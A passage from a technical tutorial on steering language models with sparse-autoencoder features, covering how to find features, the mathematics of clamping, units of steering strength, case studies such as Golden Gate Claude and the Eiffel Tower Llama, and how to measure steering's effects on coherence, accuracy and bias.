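| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |

The agents nearly matched the experts at separating texts but achieved only about half the experts' steering score. Part of this gap may come from the test's design. The agents' search tool reported only activations, so they could not try steering with a feature before submitting it, whereas some of the experts' features came from public steering presets. The benchmark therefore tests search by activation alone, and agents that could steer might do better.

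Activation can be a misleading guide to which feature to steer. In the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that was only weakly active on Portuguese, with a rank score of 4, but it scored 88.8 for steering, slightly above the experts' 85.0.

Some agents also misread their own evidence. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that had been more active on its English test text (4.50) than on its Portuguese one (3.81), and steering with the feature had no effect. While looking for a clinical symptoms feature, GLM-5.2 dismissed one feature's strong response to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. When asked to introduce itself, the model steered with that feature gave a rambling patient history.

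### A worked case: finding features for a language

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found features for particular languages using a set of contrasting prompts that is unusually easy to make. For Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 sentences in the target language and made 100 strings of random tokens of similar length. Many features that are active on Portuguese text respond to things like punctuation and spaces, and the random strings activate those features too.

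For each feature j, they calculated the share of sentences on which it was active, ρⱼ(language), and the share of random strings, ρⱼ(random). They then kept the features for which

ρⱼ(language) ≥ τ and ρⱼ(random) < τ

With the threshold τ set to 1, a feature had to be active on every sentence but not on every random string. This typically left fewer than five features per language, which the researchers ranked by their average activation on the target language.

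The filter would pass even a feature that was active on 99 of the 100 random strings, so Wong and colleagues checked the top features in two other ways. For every language except English, the top feature was strongly active on that language and almost inactive on the other four in the main analysis. The top English feature was barely active even on English text. Spanish would have been a harder test for the Portuguese feature, because none of the other four languages was closely related to Portuguese.

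Wong and colleagues also removed the directions of the top two features from the residual stream, one layer at a time. This made the model clearly worse at predicting text in the target language but had little effect on other languages. English was again the exception, since removing its features changed almost nothing. They suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts, which would spread it across many features.

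Finally, they weighted the selected decoder directions by average activation, added them together, and steered with the sum. The prompt asked for a translation without naming the target language. They calculated the score by multiplying how often the model used the right language by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Across three models and twelve languages, the method had the best average score of those tested, up to 4.7 times that of the best alternative that also used text in only one language.

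Random strings work well as counterexamples when a user is looking for a language feature, because the language is present in every token of a sentence and absent from the strings. For a concept such as flattery, they would not filter out features for politeness or sincere praise, so the user would have to write closer counterexamples, such as polite or sincerely complimentary text.

### A short procedure

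1. Search the labels, then run about ten varied prompts with the concept and ten similar ones without it. Keep the features that separate them.
2. Rank these by attribution on prompts where the concept should affect the next token.
3. Add the nearest neighbours of the best few, including any that were inactive on the prompts.
4. Raise each candidate on a neutral prompt and check whether words related to the concept become more likely.
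5. Steer with the remaining features on new prompts, at several strengths, because a label that fits at one strength may fail at another. Compare the results with a random direction of the same length.

Several signs suggest a bad choice:

- The feature is about as active on the counterexamples as on the concept.
- It follows a string of letters or a document format, whatever the text is about.
- Steering produces words that usually follow the concept, such as "school" after "primary".
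- The output barely changes until the text breaks down into repetition.
- A random direction has a similar effect.

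## How to clamp a feature

Clamping is steering that holds a feature's activation at a chosen value. This is equivalent to adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at one layer. The multiple varies from token to token because it depends on how active the feature already is.

### One forward pass

Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet by editing the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the same procedure as equations and apply it to Gemma 2. For each token, the steps are:

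1. Run the model up to the dictionary's layer and take the residual stream vector x.
2. Encode x into feature activations, and decode them into the rebuilt vector x̂.
3. Store the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
4. Replace the chosen feature's activation f with the chosen value α, leaving all the others as they are.
5. Decode the edited activations into a new vector x̂′.
6. Add the error back, which gives x′ = x̂′ + e.
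7. Run the remaining layers on x′ instead of x.

In the earlier toy case, x was (4.6, 4.0, 2.5), the rebuilt vector was (3.0, 5.2, 1.6) and the error was (1.6, −1.2, 0.9). Clamping "bridges" to 10 instead of 5 changes the rebuilt vector to (6.0, 9.2, 1.6), and adding the error back gives (7.6, 8.0, 2.5). This differs from x by (3, 4, 0), five times the "bridges" direction.

Step 6 keeps the error because the dictionary misses part of the activity. Without this step, the later layers would lose that part even with no clamp. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a version that omits the step and passes the decoded reconstruction straight to the next part of the model. Any change in behaviour could then come from the poor reconstruction as well as from the clamp, so the fair baseline is a run with the reconstruction but no clamp.

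### Why clamping is a kind of addition

The rebuilt vector is a sum with one term per feature, x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ. Changing one activation from f to α changes only that feature's term, so

x̂′ = x̂ + (α − f) d

where d is the feature's decoder direction. Adding the error to both sides turns x̂ back into x:

x′ = x + (α − f) d

The other features and the error cancel, so software can skip most of the steps and just compute f and add (α − f)d to the residual stream. For a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, computing f requires only that feature's encoder weights. A TopK autoencoder needs the whole encoder, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) note in *AxBench*, because a feature is active only if its value is among the K largest.

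The other activations stay fixed only within this sum. Encoding x′ again would also change the activation of any other feature whose encoder weights overlap with d.

Other common edits also add a multiple of d. The last two columns below give the multiple for a feature with a recorded maximum of 8 and a strength of 40.

| Edit | Vector added | Feature off (f = 0) | Feature at its maximum (f = 8) |
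|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to α | (α − f) d | 40 | 32 |
| Add a fixed vector | α d | 40 | 40 |
| Ablate | −f d | 0 | −8 |
| Clamp to −α | −(α + f) d | −40 | −48 |

Clamping a feature differs from adding a fixed vector only on tokens where the feature is already active, because clamping adds less on those tokens. If the activation stays within its recorded range, the difference is at most a fifth of the fixed vector at five times the maximum activation, and at most a tenth at ten times. The difference grows once the model starts writing about the concept, because the feature is then active on the model's own words.

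Ablation does nothing on tokens where the feature is off, which for most features is nearly all of them. A negative clamp pushes against the feature's direction on every token. The encoder never produces a negative activation, so no text can put the feature in this state. The autoencoder's training also doesn't make the reverse of a direction represent the opposite concept. Negative clamps can still have clear effects, as with the feature for code errors described in a later section.

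Wu and colleagues also tried a minimum clamp, which raises the feature's activation to the target if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This differs from an ordinary clamp only when the feature's natural activation exceeds the target.

In papers, "feature steering" can mean either clamping or adding, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing two results. Tan and colleagues, for example, define it as adding αd.

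### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream vector at some token has length 100. The feature's decoder direction has length 1, and its dot product with the vector is 2. The feature's activation is also 2, and its recorded maximum is 8. The activation and the dot product can differ because the activation comes from the encoder. In the toy case, they were 5 and 5.96 for "bridges".

Clamping to five times the maximum means α = 40, so the edit adds 38d. The new squared length is

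100² + 2 × 38 × 2 + 38² = 11,596

which gives a length of about 108. The cosine similarity with the original vector is (100² + 38 × 2) / (100 × 107.7), or 0.94. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Clamp to | Multiple of d added | New length | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | −2 | 100 | 1.00 |
| The maximum | 6 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 5 × the maximum | 38 | 108 | 0.94 |
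| 10 × the maximum | 78 | 128 | 0.79 |
| 100 × the maximum | 798 | 806 | 0.14 |
| −5 × the maximum | −42 | 108 | 0.92 |

Raising the feature to its maximum value in ordinary text barely changes the vector. At ten times the maximum, the vector still points mostly in its original direction. At a hundred times the maximum, it points almost entirely along d, regardless of the token.

The cosine is more informative than the length. In Llama and similar models, each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so lengthening a vector without changing its direction has little effect on the next layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could recognise concepts about as well after all the vectors were scaled to one length, but did little better than chance when given only the lengths. However, preserving the length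 is not enough to make steering safe. The paper compares two methods that preserve it, and they affected output quality differently.

### Units of strength

Researchers report steering strength in several units, and converting between them usually takes numbers that the papers leave out.

**Multiples of the maximum activation** show how far a clamp goes beyond what ordinary text produces. The maximum depends on which texts the researchers searched. Templeton and colleagues used the autoencoder's training text, while *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses a multilingual collection. This choice may not matter much, since steering scores hardly changed when Wu and colleagues replaced the maxima listed on Neuronpedia with ones from their own evaluation texts.

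The larger problem is that a feature's maximum doesn't measure the rest of the activity. In the worked example, the maximum is 8% of the vector's length. If it were 30%, a clamp at ten times the maximum would add a vector about three times as long as the original, and the cosine between the original and clamped vectors would fall from 0.79 to roughly 0.3.

**Raw coefficients** are values of α. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values from 100 to 575 for each feature in Gemma 2 9B, whereas the best value in the Llama experiment below was 8.5. These numbers don't show which model received the stronger push, because the residual stream differs in length between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that it tends to be longer in larger models, but that most papers still report raw units. The steering vector's length also matters if it isn't 1.

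**Fractions of the activity's length** come closest to a common scale. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer:

η = ‖added vector‖ / average ‖x‖

If the added vector is perpendicular to x and x has average length, the cosine between x and the steered vector is 1/√(1 + η²). This is 0.89 for η = 0.5, 0.71 for η = 1 and 0.45 for η = 2.

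*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the added vector to the length of each token's activation vector. The two methods can differ greatly on the few tokens with massive activations. These tokens raise Raj's average, which makes η smaller than it would be if measured on ordinary tokens alone. Using the median would avoid this. Per-token scaling adds a very large vector to these same tokens. *A Geometric Account* found that lengths vary much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so a single average describes Gemma less well.

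Even a steering strength set as a fraction of the activity's length can mislead if the natural differences between texts are small. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a model that reads text and images, using the average difference in activity between two classes of examples. In the layers it used, the residual stream's average length was 244 to 391, but the steering vectors were only 33 to 59 long. A push as long as the residual stream would have been about seven times as large as the difference between the classes, so the paper uses the steering vector's own length as its unit.

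None of these units guarantees equal effects, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) therefore set the strength by its effect when they collected data on thousands of vectors, scaling each vector until the model's loss rose by 0.5. For a single experiment, it is enough to report α, the length of d, the feature's maximum and the typical activity length. A reader can work out the first three units from these.

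### Golden Gate Claude

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues typically experimented with values from −10 to 10 times a feature's maximum. The value needed varied by feature, but it usually had to be outside the range observed in the training text to produce interesting results. They suspected this was because they changed only one feature at a time, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active together. At around ±100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly.

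When researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. When they clamped the transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that otherwise would not have included one. Neither feature was active on the prompt before clamping.

Anthropic then put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours in May 2024. Most of its answers drifted towards the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that, when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and spending the money on the toll. Its love story was about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In Willison's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

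Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, describes the demonstration as adding the feature's vector to the model's representation of every word. This is nearly right even if Anthropic used clamping, because clamping adds the full αd wherever the feature is off, which is on almost every word. The demonstration involved no hidden instruction in the prompt and no further training.

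Anthropic called the change "precise, surgical". This fairly describes its location, a single direction in one layer, but the change can still be large. The announcement doesn't give the strength used in the demonstration, which may differ from the factor of 10 in the paper. Anthropic also didn't publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and without knowing the typical length of the model's activity, outsiders can't convert that factor into a fraction of that length.

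### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the demonstration with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The dictionary for layer 15, about halfway through the model, had one clear feature for the Eiffel Tower, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77.

The useful range of coefficients was narrow and depended on the prompt. When Louapre asked the model who it was, adding the feature's direction with a coefficient of 8 made it claim to be a large metal structure, and a coefficient of 11 made it produce repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

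Louapre then tested a range of coefficients on 50 prompts and had a language model score the answers, as in AxBench. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, references to the tower became common, but fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly. Above 10, the output became strings like "E E E E". The best coefficient was 8.5, roughly half the typical length of that layer's activation vector.

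This result helps to explain why Anthropic's multiples of five to ten times the maximum did not work in this model. They would give coefficients of about 24 to 48, or 1.4 to 2.8 times the activity's length, and Louapre found that values above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The best coefficient was 1.8 times the maximum. Louapre could not say why Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated higher multiples. One possible reason is that the Golden Gate feature's maximum is a much smaller fraction of the activity's length in Claude 3 Sonnet.

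**Clamping worked better than adding.** Louapre compared the two at 8.5 on a larger set of prompts, and clamping produced more references to the tower without reducing the other scores. Louapre suggests that clamping may prevent excessive activations on tokens where the feature is already active, or may counteract other features that suppress the concept.

The formula supports the first explanation. An activation is never negative, so clamping to 8.5 never pushes harder than adding 8.5. If Louapre clamped the encoder's activation in the standard way, any benefit must come from pushing less on some tokens. That could matter at such a low multiple, because on a token where the feature is at its maximum, clamping adds only 3.7d instead of 8.5d.

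Wu and colleagues found the opposite in a much broader test of 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They tried 14 strengths from 0.4 to 100 times the maximum, and clamping did worse than adding on average, though it did much better in the larger model. Only for Gemma 2 2B did they steer the instruction-tuned model with a dictionary from the base model. This mismatch might affect clamping more than adding, because clamping relies on the encoder as well as the decoder. For now, adding is the simpler default, but both methods are worth testing on each model.

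**Using more features helped little.** Louapre found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower in seven layers and optimised the strengths of two of them, then of eight. Fluency and instruction-following improved, references to the tower became slightly less common, and the combined score barely rose. The features may have been redundant, since some responded to the same texts. The search may also have missed the best combination, because the scores were noisy.

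This is only a weak test of Templeton and colleagues' idea that a lone feature needs a high value because the features that usually occur with it are missing. Louapre deliberately excluded the most likely co-occurring features, those for Paris, towers and other landmarks. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts* does steer with several features in several layers, on the grounds that features for the same language naturally occur together.

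Changing the sampling settings helped more than adding features. Lowering the temperature, which makes the choice of each token less random, and mildly penalizing repeated tokens made the answers more fluent without reducing references to the Eiffel Tower. A simple instruction to mention the tower still worked far better than basic steering, with a combined score of 1.67 out of 2 compared with 0.44.

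### Which layer and which tokens

The usual advice is to steer in the middle layers, where features tend to be more abstract, but the choice is often limited to layers that have a dictionary. The dictionaries Louapre used covered only every fourth layer, from 3 to 27.

A strength that works in one layer needs rescaling for another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the activation vector grows roughly in proportion to the layer number, so a coefficient of 8.5 in layer 15 corresponds to about 15 in layer 27. Comparing layers at the same raw coefficient would therefore favour whichever layer that coefficient suited.

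Raj's procedure avoids this by trying several strengths per layer. It was designed for steering vectors made from contrasting examples, but it would also work for features. Raj first steered every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1 to find where the behaviour changed most. Raj then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 on nine layers around that point and chose the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. The final test used separate examples, so a layer that did well during selection by chance had no advantage.

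Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, who included the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Steering the prompt changes how the later layers process the question, which may cause the model to misread it. Raj instead began steering at the start of the answer, so the steering did not affect how the model processed the question.

The steering strength can also change as the answer proceeds. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) uses a strength that decays token by token. This makes sense if the aim is to start an answer in a certain style, because the model's earlier words remain in its context after the steering fades. A constant strength is more natural for a concept that should appear throughout a long answer.

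### Vectors built to hit target features

Some decoder directions make the model write what usually follows a concept, as the "primary" feature did when it produced "school". Chalnev and colleagues found that a Gemma 2 2B feature for months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", made the model write the digits of years. They therefore looked for the vector that makes a chosen feature more active in the text the model writes.

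To measure a vector's effects, they generated texts with and without it, then ran both sets through the unsteered model and the sparse autoencoder. The difference in each feature's average activation gives a list of effects, y. They did this for 50,000 vectors, taken from a larger dictionary for the same layer, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of any vector v:

ŷ = vM + c

M has one column for each of the 16,384 features in the smaller dictionary. Column Mⱼ is the direction that raises the predicted effect on feature j fastest. The constant c contains the effects that the formula predicts regardless of the vector. To target feature j, Chalnev and colleagues used

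s = Mⱼ / ‖Mⱼ‖ − Mc / ‖Mc‖

and scaled the result to length 1. The direction Mc is the one that most increases the effects in c, so subtracting it should reduce side effects common to many vectors.

The researchers compared this method with decoder directions and with contrastive vectors, which are the average difference in activity between prompts with and without a concept. A language model scored the steered texts for topic and coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. The table gives the best result across the strengths tested.

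| Topic | Targeted vector | Contrastive vector | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Weddings | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Anger | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Christianity | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Average of nine topics | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The targeted vectors were best on seven of the nine topics. Much of their lead comes from London, but without it the averages would still be 0.34, 0.24 and 0.14. Targeting did not remove every side effect. At very high strengths, the London vector made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. Results on Gemma 2 9B were broadly similar, although contrastive vectors sometimes did better. The method needs a feature for the concept and a lot of generated text, but once M is fitted, making a vector for any other feature in the dictionary takes almost no extra computation.

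*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) starts from a contrastive vector instead. It subtracts features whose explanations suggest they are irrelevant to the concept and adds features whose explanations match it. This could help when there are few examples, because the contrastive vector then includes accidental differences between them, but it depends on accurate explanations.

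A more recent approach optimises the activations of many features for each answer. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, applied it to attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token draws information from. For each type of answer k, such as a short or a safe path through a grid, they averaged the feature activations over examples to get a prototype pₖ. They then encoded an unsteered answer as a list of activations z and calculated how well it matched each type:

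qₖ = exp(−‖z − pₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − pⱼ‖²)

Repeated small steps change z to increase q for the target type T. Working out the gradient of log q shows that each step is proportional to

p_T − Σₖ qₖ pₖ

This is the target prototype minus the average of the prototypes, weighted by their current match. As the match with the target approaches 1, the difference and therefore the steps shrink to zero. The amount of steering thus depends on how well the text already fits, whereas a clamp holds the same value regardless. The decoded result replaces the original queries and the reconstruction error is not added back, so a run with reconstruction alone is a useful baseline here too.

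Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also found that, at the same strength, steering the residual stream changed later layers 10 to 100 times as much as steering the queries. This comparison has the same problem as raw coefficients, because equal strengths in different spaces need not be equally large edits. More convincingly, they found that steering the queries was similarly successful on the grid task while changing next-token probabilities much less.

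## How to set the strength and measure the effects

To set the steering strength, a user runs a dose-response test, scoring answers to the same prompts at a range of strengths. The intended effect, text quality and factual accuracy need separate scores because they can change at different strengths.

Goodfire steered Llama 3.3 70B to talk like a pirate and asked it about the Andromeda Galaxy. Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 on how coherent it was and how much it sounded like a pirate. A few pirate expressions appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style shifted completely at about 0.5. At 0.6, most facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model gave measurements in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the answer still got a high score.

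Claude wasn't told to check the facts, so its score gave no reason to stop at 0.6. Goodfire suggests asking the judge to assess accuracy, possibly as a separate score, but warns that similar problems may remain.

### What a full test includes

1. **A sweep of strengths.** It should include zero, both signs, and values high enough to break the text. A coarse sweep finds where behaviour changes, and a finer one then covers that range.
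2. **Target and unrelated prompts.** The effect should appear on the first and not on the second. For a feature related to self-reflection, the unrelated prompts might ask for a soup recipe or how to change a tyre.
3. **Several answers per prompt**, because sampling makes answers vary even at one strength.
4. **Random directions of the same size**, to show what any push of that size would do.
5. **Separate scores** for the concept, coherence and accuracy, with a benchmark of questions that have known answers.
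6. **Held-out prompts**, which play no part in choosing the strength.

Held-out prompts matter because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose ten strengths each have a true success rate of 50%, and a user tests each on 20 answers. The highest-scoring strength would succeed on about 67% of those answers on average, but only about 50% on a second set of prompts.

### Why strong steering ends in repetition

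Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which the steered vector directly determines the token scores. In this model, steering at strength α changes the probability of token z from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(α M(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(α M(z′))

where the sum covers all tokens z′. M(z) is the average log probability of the token in contexts about the concept, minus its average in other contexts. A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the current average for all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This average itself rises with α, so most tokens eventually fall behind.

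Suppose the model has only three possible next words: "star", with M = 0, "ship", with M = 1, and "ahoy", with M = 2.

| α | "star" | "ship" | "ahoy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

As steering strength increases, the combined share of the two nautical words rises along an S-curve from 10% to almost 100%. But the share of "ship" peaks at about 32% and then declines, until the model nearly always picks "ahoy". The useful range of strengths lies between where the concept becomes common and where a few words dominate the output.

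Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. They also showed that the peaks depend on the context, so a sweep on a single prompt is not enough. This fits the earlier Eiffel Tower experiment. Their analysis assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that the steering vector is a difference of averages. For a dictionary feature, it therefore predicts the shape of the curves better than the exact strengths.

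### The social-bias study

In *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues ran a much larger test on Claude 3 Sonnet. They picked 29 features from the 34M dictionary, mostly related to social bias, political views and neutrality, and steered with each one at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured capability with two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (general and academic knowledge) and PubMedQA (medical research). For bias, they used BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and a set of questions on abortion and immigration. The model answered each question ten times.

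MMLU accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers, and PubMedQA gave a similar result. They therefore measured bias only within this range. Most of the changes reported below are between a strength of −5 and a strength of 5, and the post does not make clear whether they are in percentage points.

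| Feature | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | From 25% to nearly 0% |
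| Multiple perspectives (0 to 5) | Age bias score | −17% |
| Multiple perspectives (0 to 5) | Overall bias score | About −3% |

Two rows show off-target effects that you would not predict from the feature labels. The gender feature changed the age score more than the gender score, and the abortion feature affected immigration answers over five times as much as the immigration feature did. The gender feature also raised gender bias, although you could expect the opposite from its label.

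Some of the off-target effects may occur because the model already associates certain political views with each other. Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, also instructed the unsteered model to adopt different views on abortion. Its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51% depending on the instruction, so ordinary prompts have off-target effects too.

The most promising features were "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", which tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. Of the two, only "neutrality and impartiality" reduced accuracy on BBQ, and it did so slightly.

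Multiple-choice scores miss changes in free text. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered versions with "he" and "she". With the gender bias feature set to 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing was historically a female profession. At 12, it talked about elementary school teachers instead. The study reports no runs with random directions, which would have shown how much of an effect, such as the 13% change in age bias, comes from steering in general. Its list of features includes Asian food and American history, which could serve as a rough substitute.

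### Keeping coherence and accuracy apart

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour, coherence and accuracy on the same answers. It tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description such as "be funny" and chooses several features and their values. The test used 14 descriptions and 171 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence out of 5.

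| Model | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Individual results differ widely from the averages. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its accuracy at 61%, while steering it to be funny reduced it to 32%. The behaviour scores also understate some effects, since answers to exam questions already sound professional and cannot become much more so. Auto Steer chose the values, so the results do not show whether weaker steering would have kept most of the effect with less loss of accuracy.

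Coherence and accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.3 across individual answers, so one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. A coherence score can't replace an accuracy score, as the fluent but false pirate answers also show.

Steering may also lower an accuracy score by stopping the model from giving correct answers in the required format. Sprejer and colleagues counted answers without the required tag as wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), steering Gemma 3 12B with one feature reduced its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25%, so many of the steered answers were probably missing or unreadable. Counting these separately from wrong answers would distinguish formatting failures from a loss of knowledge.

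### One feature, two voices

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with it at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that one strength is not enough. They propose a grid that combines different strengths with three kinds of steering: with the feature alone, with several features together, and with a random direction of matched size.

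The main example is a feature in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer". The texts that activated it most strongly often began with statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". At every strength, the model answered eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, 12 times each. Strength is the length of the added vector. The residual stream's average length was about 1,577 on a set of prompts and 840 on the answers, so a strength of 500 was large.

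| | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged by the usual detector | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Diversity ratio | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Free of recycled phrasing | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Raising the feature removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the label described the feature's effect. At +500, the model instead spoke like a philosopher, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of this voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. At +1000, the model only repeated phrases in this voice.

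To check the label, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave answers steered at +500 to two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, without revealing that they were steered. Both runs described an introspective, philosophical framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". Writing a new label from the steered texts and comparing it with the original could be an easy addition to any sweep.

### Measuring coherence

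The usual detector in the table flags an answer only if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. It therefore misses answers that keep returning to the same phrase. At +500, it flagged nothing, although 84 of the 96 answers recycled phrases.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore added two measures. The first is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The diversity ratio is the average type-token ratio of the steered answers divided by that of the unsteered answers to the same prompts. The second measure counts an answer as intact if no sequence of five words appears twice and the type-token ratio is at least 0.60. Longer texts repeat more words, so the comparison is fairest between answers of similar length. Recipes and instructions also repeat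 phrases naturally, so the diversity ratio is more useful than the fixed threshold for comparing different kinds of prompt. The researchers have not calibrated the threshold against human ratings.

Another common measure is surprise, the average negative log probability per token that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. A limit on surprise can reject text in a new voice while accepting broken text. The contemplative answers were 6.8 times as surprising as unsteered ones. Answers from another feature, which consisted of isolated words separated by commas, were only 1.3 times as surprising because repetition is easy to predict.

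The contemplative voice is only a partial success, since most answers at +500 recycled phrases. A feature in Gemma 2 2B gives clearer evidence that steering can produce a new voice. Its label combined AI disclaimers with comparisons to humans. Steering it to −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written mainly as "we" instead of "I" from 5.6% to 100%. The diversity ratio was 0.98, the usual detector flagged nothing, and 88.9% of answers were intact, so the new voice was not a by-product of broken text, although it did not fully replace the disclaimers.

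Another Qwen feature, labelled as humans creating art, raised the share of answers with philosophical words from 0% at −1000 to 98.6% at +500, with only a small decline at +1000. A falling concept score is evidence of a second effect only if the text stays coherent. The score for a feature for metaphysical questions seemed to rise and then fall, like that of the disclaimer feature, but at +1000, where it fell to 1.4%, 88.9% of the answers were loops or nonsense.

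Nobody knows how common such second effects are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features using 12,000 answers and found no other clear case. But their automatic rule could not have detected the disclaimer feature's switch, and Qwen's text was usually already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style.

### Steering three features together

The researchers also steered Qwen with three features at once: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Several pushes add up to a larger one, so the size has to be calculated before comparing it with a single feature. For three directions of length 1, the length of their sum is

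√(3 + 2(c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃))

where each c is the cosine similarity of a pair. The similarities were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, which gives 1.91. Steering all three at −500 therefore pushed about as hard as steering one at −955.

Steering any one of the three features at −500 left recipes and instructions readable. Steering all three together made some answers keep their format but lose their content. For example, a tomato soup recipe still had headings and a difficulty level, but it gave invented codes instead of quantities.

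When steering adds philosophy to answers on unrelated topics, much of the difference between using one feature and using three comes from the size of the change to the residual stream. Steering all three features at +500 put philosophical words into 88.9% of answers about soup, engines and tyres. Steering the philosophy feature alone put them into none of the answers at +500 but 55.6% at +1000, which changed the residual stream by about as much as the three features did at +500. Both of these settings made the text very repetitive, so neither produced coherent philosophical recipes. Steering a feature in Llama 3.1 8B worked better. It brought the feature's typical vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers to each unrelated prompt, and 83.3% of those answers were intact.

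### Random directions

To make a random direction, a user draws each entry of a vector from a normal distribution, then scales the vector to the same length as the one that steering with the feature adds. With clamping, that length varies from token to token, so the random vector's length should too.

The table compares steering interventions on Qwen that changed the residual stream by similar amounts. The placeholder column counts answers that contain invented codes like those in the soup recipe.

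| Push | Placeholder text | Usual detector | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
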